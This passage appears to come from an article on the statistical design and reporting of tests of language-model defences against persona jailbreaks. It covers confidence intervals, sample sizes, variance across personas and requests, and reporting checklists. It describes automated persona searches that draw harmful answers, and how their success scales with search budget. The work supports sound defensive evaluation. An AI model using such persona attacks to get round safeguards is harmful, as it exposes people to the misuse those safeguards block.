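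With the self-reminder, Niloy and Rahaman recorded two successful attacks in 20 on Mistral-7B. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* the number of independent tries, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 in 20, this gives about 3% to 30%. The interval for the ten successes in 20 without the reminder is 30% to 70%. Niloy and Rahaman used Student's *t*-distribution for the intervals in their main results, which works reasonably well for 250 prompts per model. For 2 in 20, it would give an interval from −4% to 24%, which includes impossible rates.

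When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is the rate at which a run of failures that long would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* is about 1% with 300 failures but about 14% with only 20, so a defence that lets through one attack in eight could get a perfect score in a test of 20 attacks.

Weak attacks also require much larger samples. Suppose a defence halves the harmful rate, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. The tester needs about 40 independent requests in each condition if the undefended rate is 60%, but about 1,140 if it is 4%. Finding a stronger persona may therefore take less work than collecting enough requests to test the defence with a weak one.

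These calculations assume independent tries, but repeated responses to the same persona and request are not independent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses part of this problem by distinguishing a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

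NIST also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In one example, models averaged about 83% on both problems about tables and problems about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Adding questions would therefore help most with the tables, while repeating answers would be relatively more useful for the fallacies.

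A persona test has another source of variation, because some personas work much better than others. For *M* personas, *N* requests and *K* responses to each pairing, the variance of the average attack success rate is roughly

σ²(personas)/*M* + σ²(requests)/*N* + σ²(responses)/(*MNK*)

Extra responses reduce only the last term. (The formula leaves out the variation peculiar to particular pairings, which extra responses would not reduce either.) Suppose that the three standard deviations are 20, 25 and 35 percentage points. These are the resulting standard errors:

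| Personas | Requests | Responses per pairing | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 14.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 14.0 points |
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 300 | 7.9 points |

Collecting ten times as many responses barely reduces the error, whereas spreading the original 300 over more personas and requests nearly halves it. The tester should therefore sample more personas and requests, and use repeated responses mainly to find out what an attacker could get by retrying. Testing the same personas and requests with the defence off and on also reduces the error, because some of the variation cancels out when the two results are compared.

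Many personas from a single search are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they descend from the same few characters and can end up very similar, like the self-mocking ones from the GPT-4o search. To find out how much the result depends on luck, the tester has to repeat the whole search from different starting points. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of their search five times when they compared ways of creating new personas, so repetition is practical at least for shorter searches.

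The limit of 1% from 300 failures has the same restriction. If all 300 requests used one persona, the limit applies to that persona on similar requests, not to personas found later.

### What to report

Official guidance covers only parts of this design. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is a draft on benchmark tests, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NAAIMES builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and, when they revise a test repeatedly, record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Both practices would improve most persona tests. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.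 A persona test without an undefended baseline would have poor internal validity, because evaluators could not tell whether the defence caused the refusals.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is more directly relevant because it covers safeguards against misuse. AISI recommends that developers state what a safeguard must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can include attacks by people, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets, and AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of it. The four-part persona test would fit into the evidence stage and show why a good result on an existing dataset cannot replace a new search.

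Naming the attacker in advance gives the tester a reason to choose a particular search budget. A search with 87,000 responses may be more than a curious teenager would attempt, but a small criminal group could easily run one. A developer worried about such a group should therefore test with more than a few hundred responses.

A report on a persona defence should then state:

- the date and the exact configuration, including the model version, system prompt, filters and position of the persona
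- what the attacker knew about the defence and could observe, since Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see the probabilities of its outputs, and those who see only the text
- where the transferred personas came from, and the method, starting pool, number of responses and number of repeats for each new search
- all four attack success rates as counts, with the number of tries per request
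- the judge's instructions and its error rates on answers given in character
- the results of the controls, including refusals of harmless requests with and without personas
- confidence intervals, and whether they cover new requests, new personas or both.

Nasr and colleagues also urge developers to try to break their own defences by hand, since developers often know best where those defences are weak. They recommend releasing the code in a form that others can easily attack. They warn against treating their automated attacks as a target, because a defence tuned to defeat one automated attack may still be weak against others.

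For the invented defence that held, a developer could write: "With the defence on, a search that used 87,000 responses found a persona that drew harmful answers to 21 of 300 new requests (7%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 10% for similar requests). With the defence off, the same search found a persona that drew harmful answers to 210." The developer could add that the defence greatly reduced the success of this search at this budget. It would be too strong to say that the defence "resists persona attacks", because the test used one search method and the interval does not cover other personas. The result applies only to the configuration tested, so the developer would need to repeat the searches after changing the model or its system prompt.
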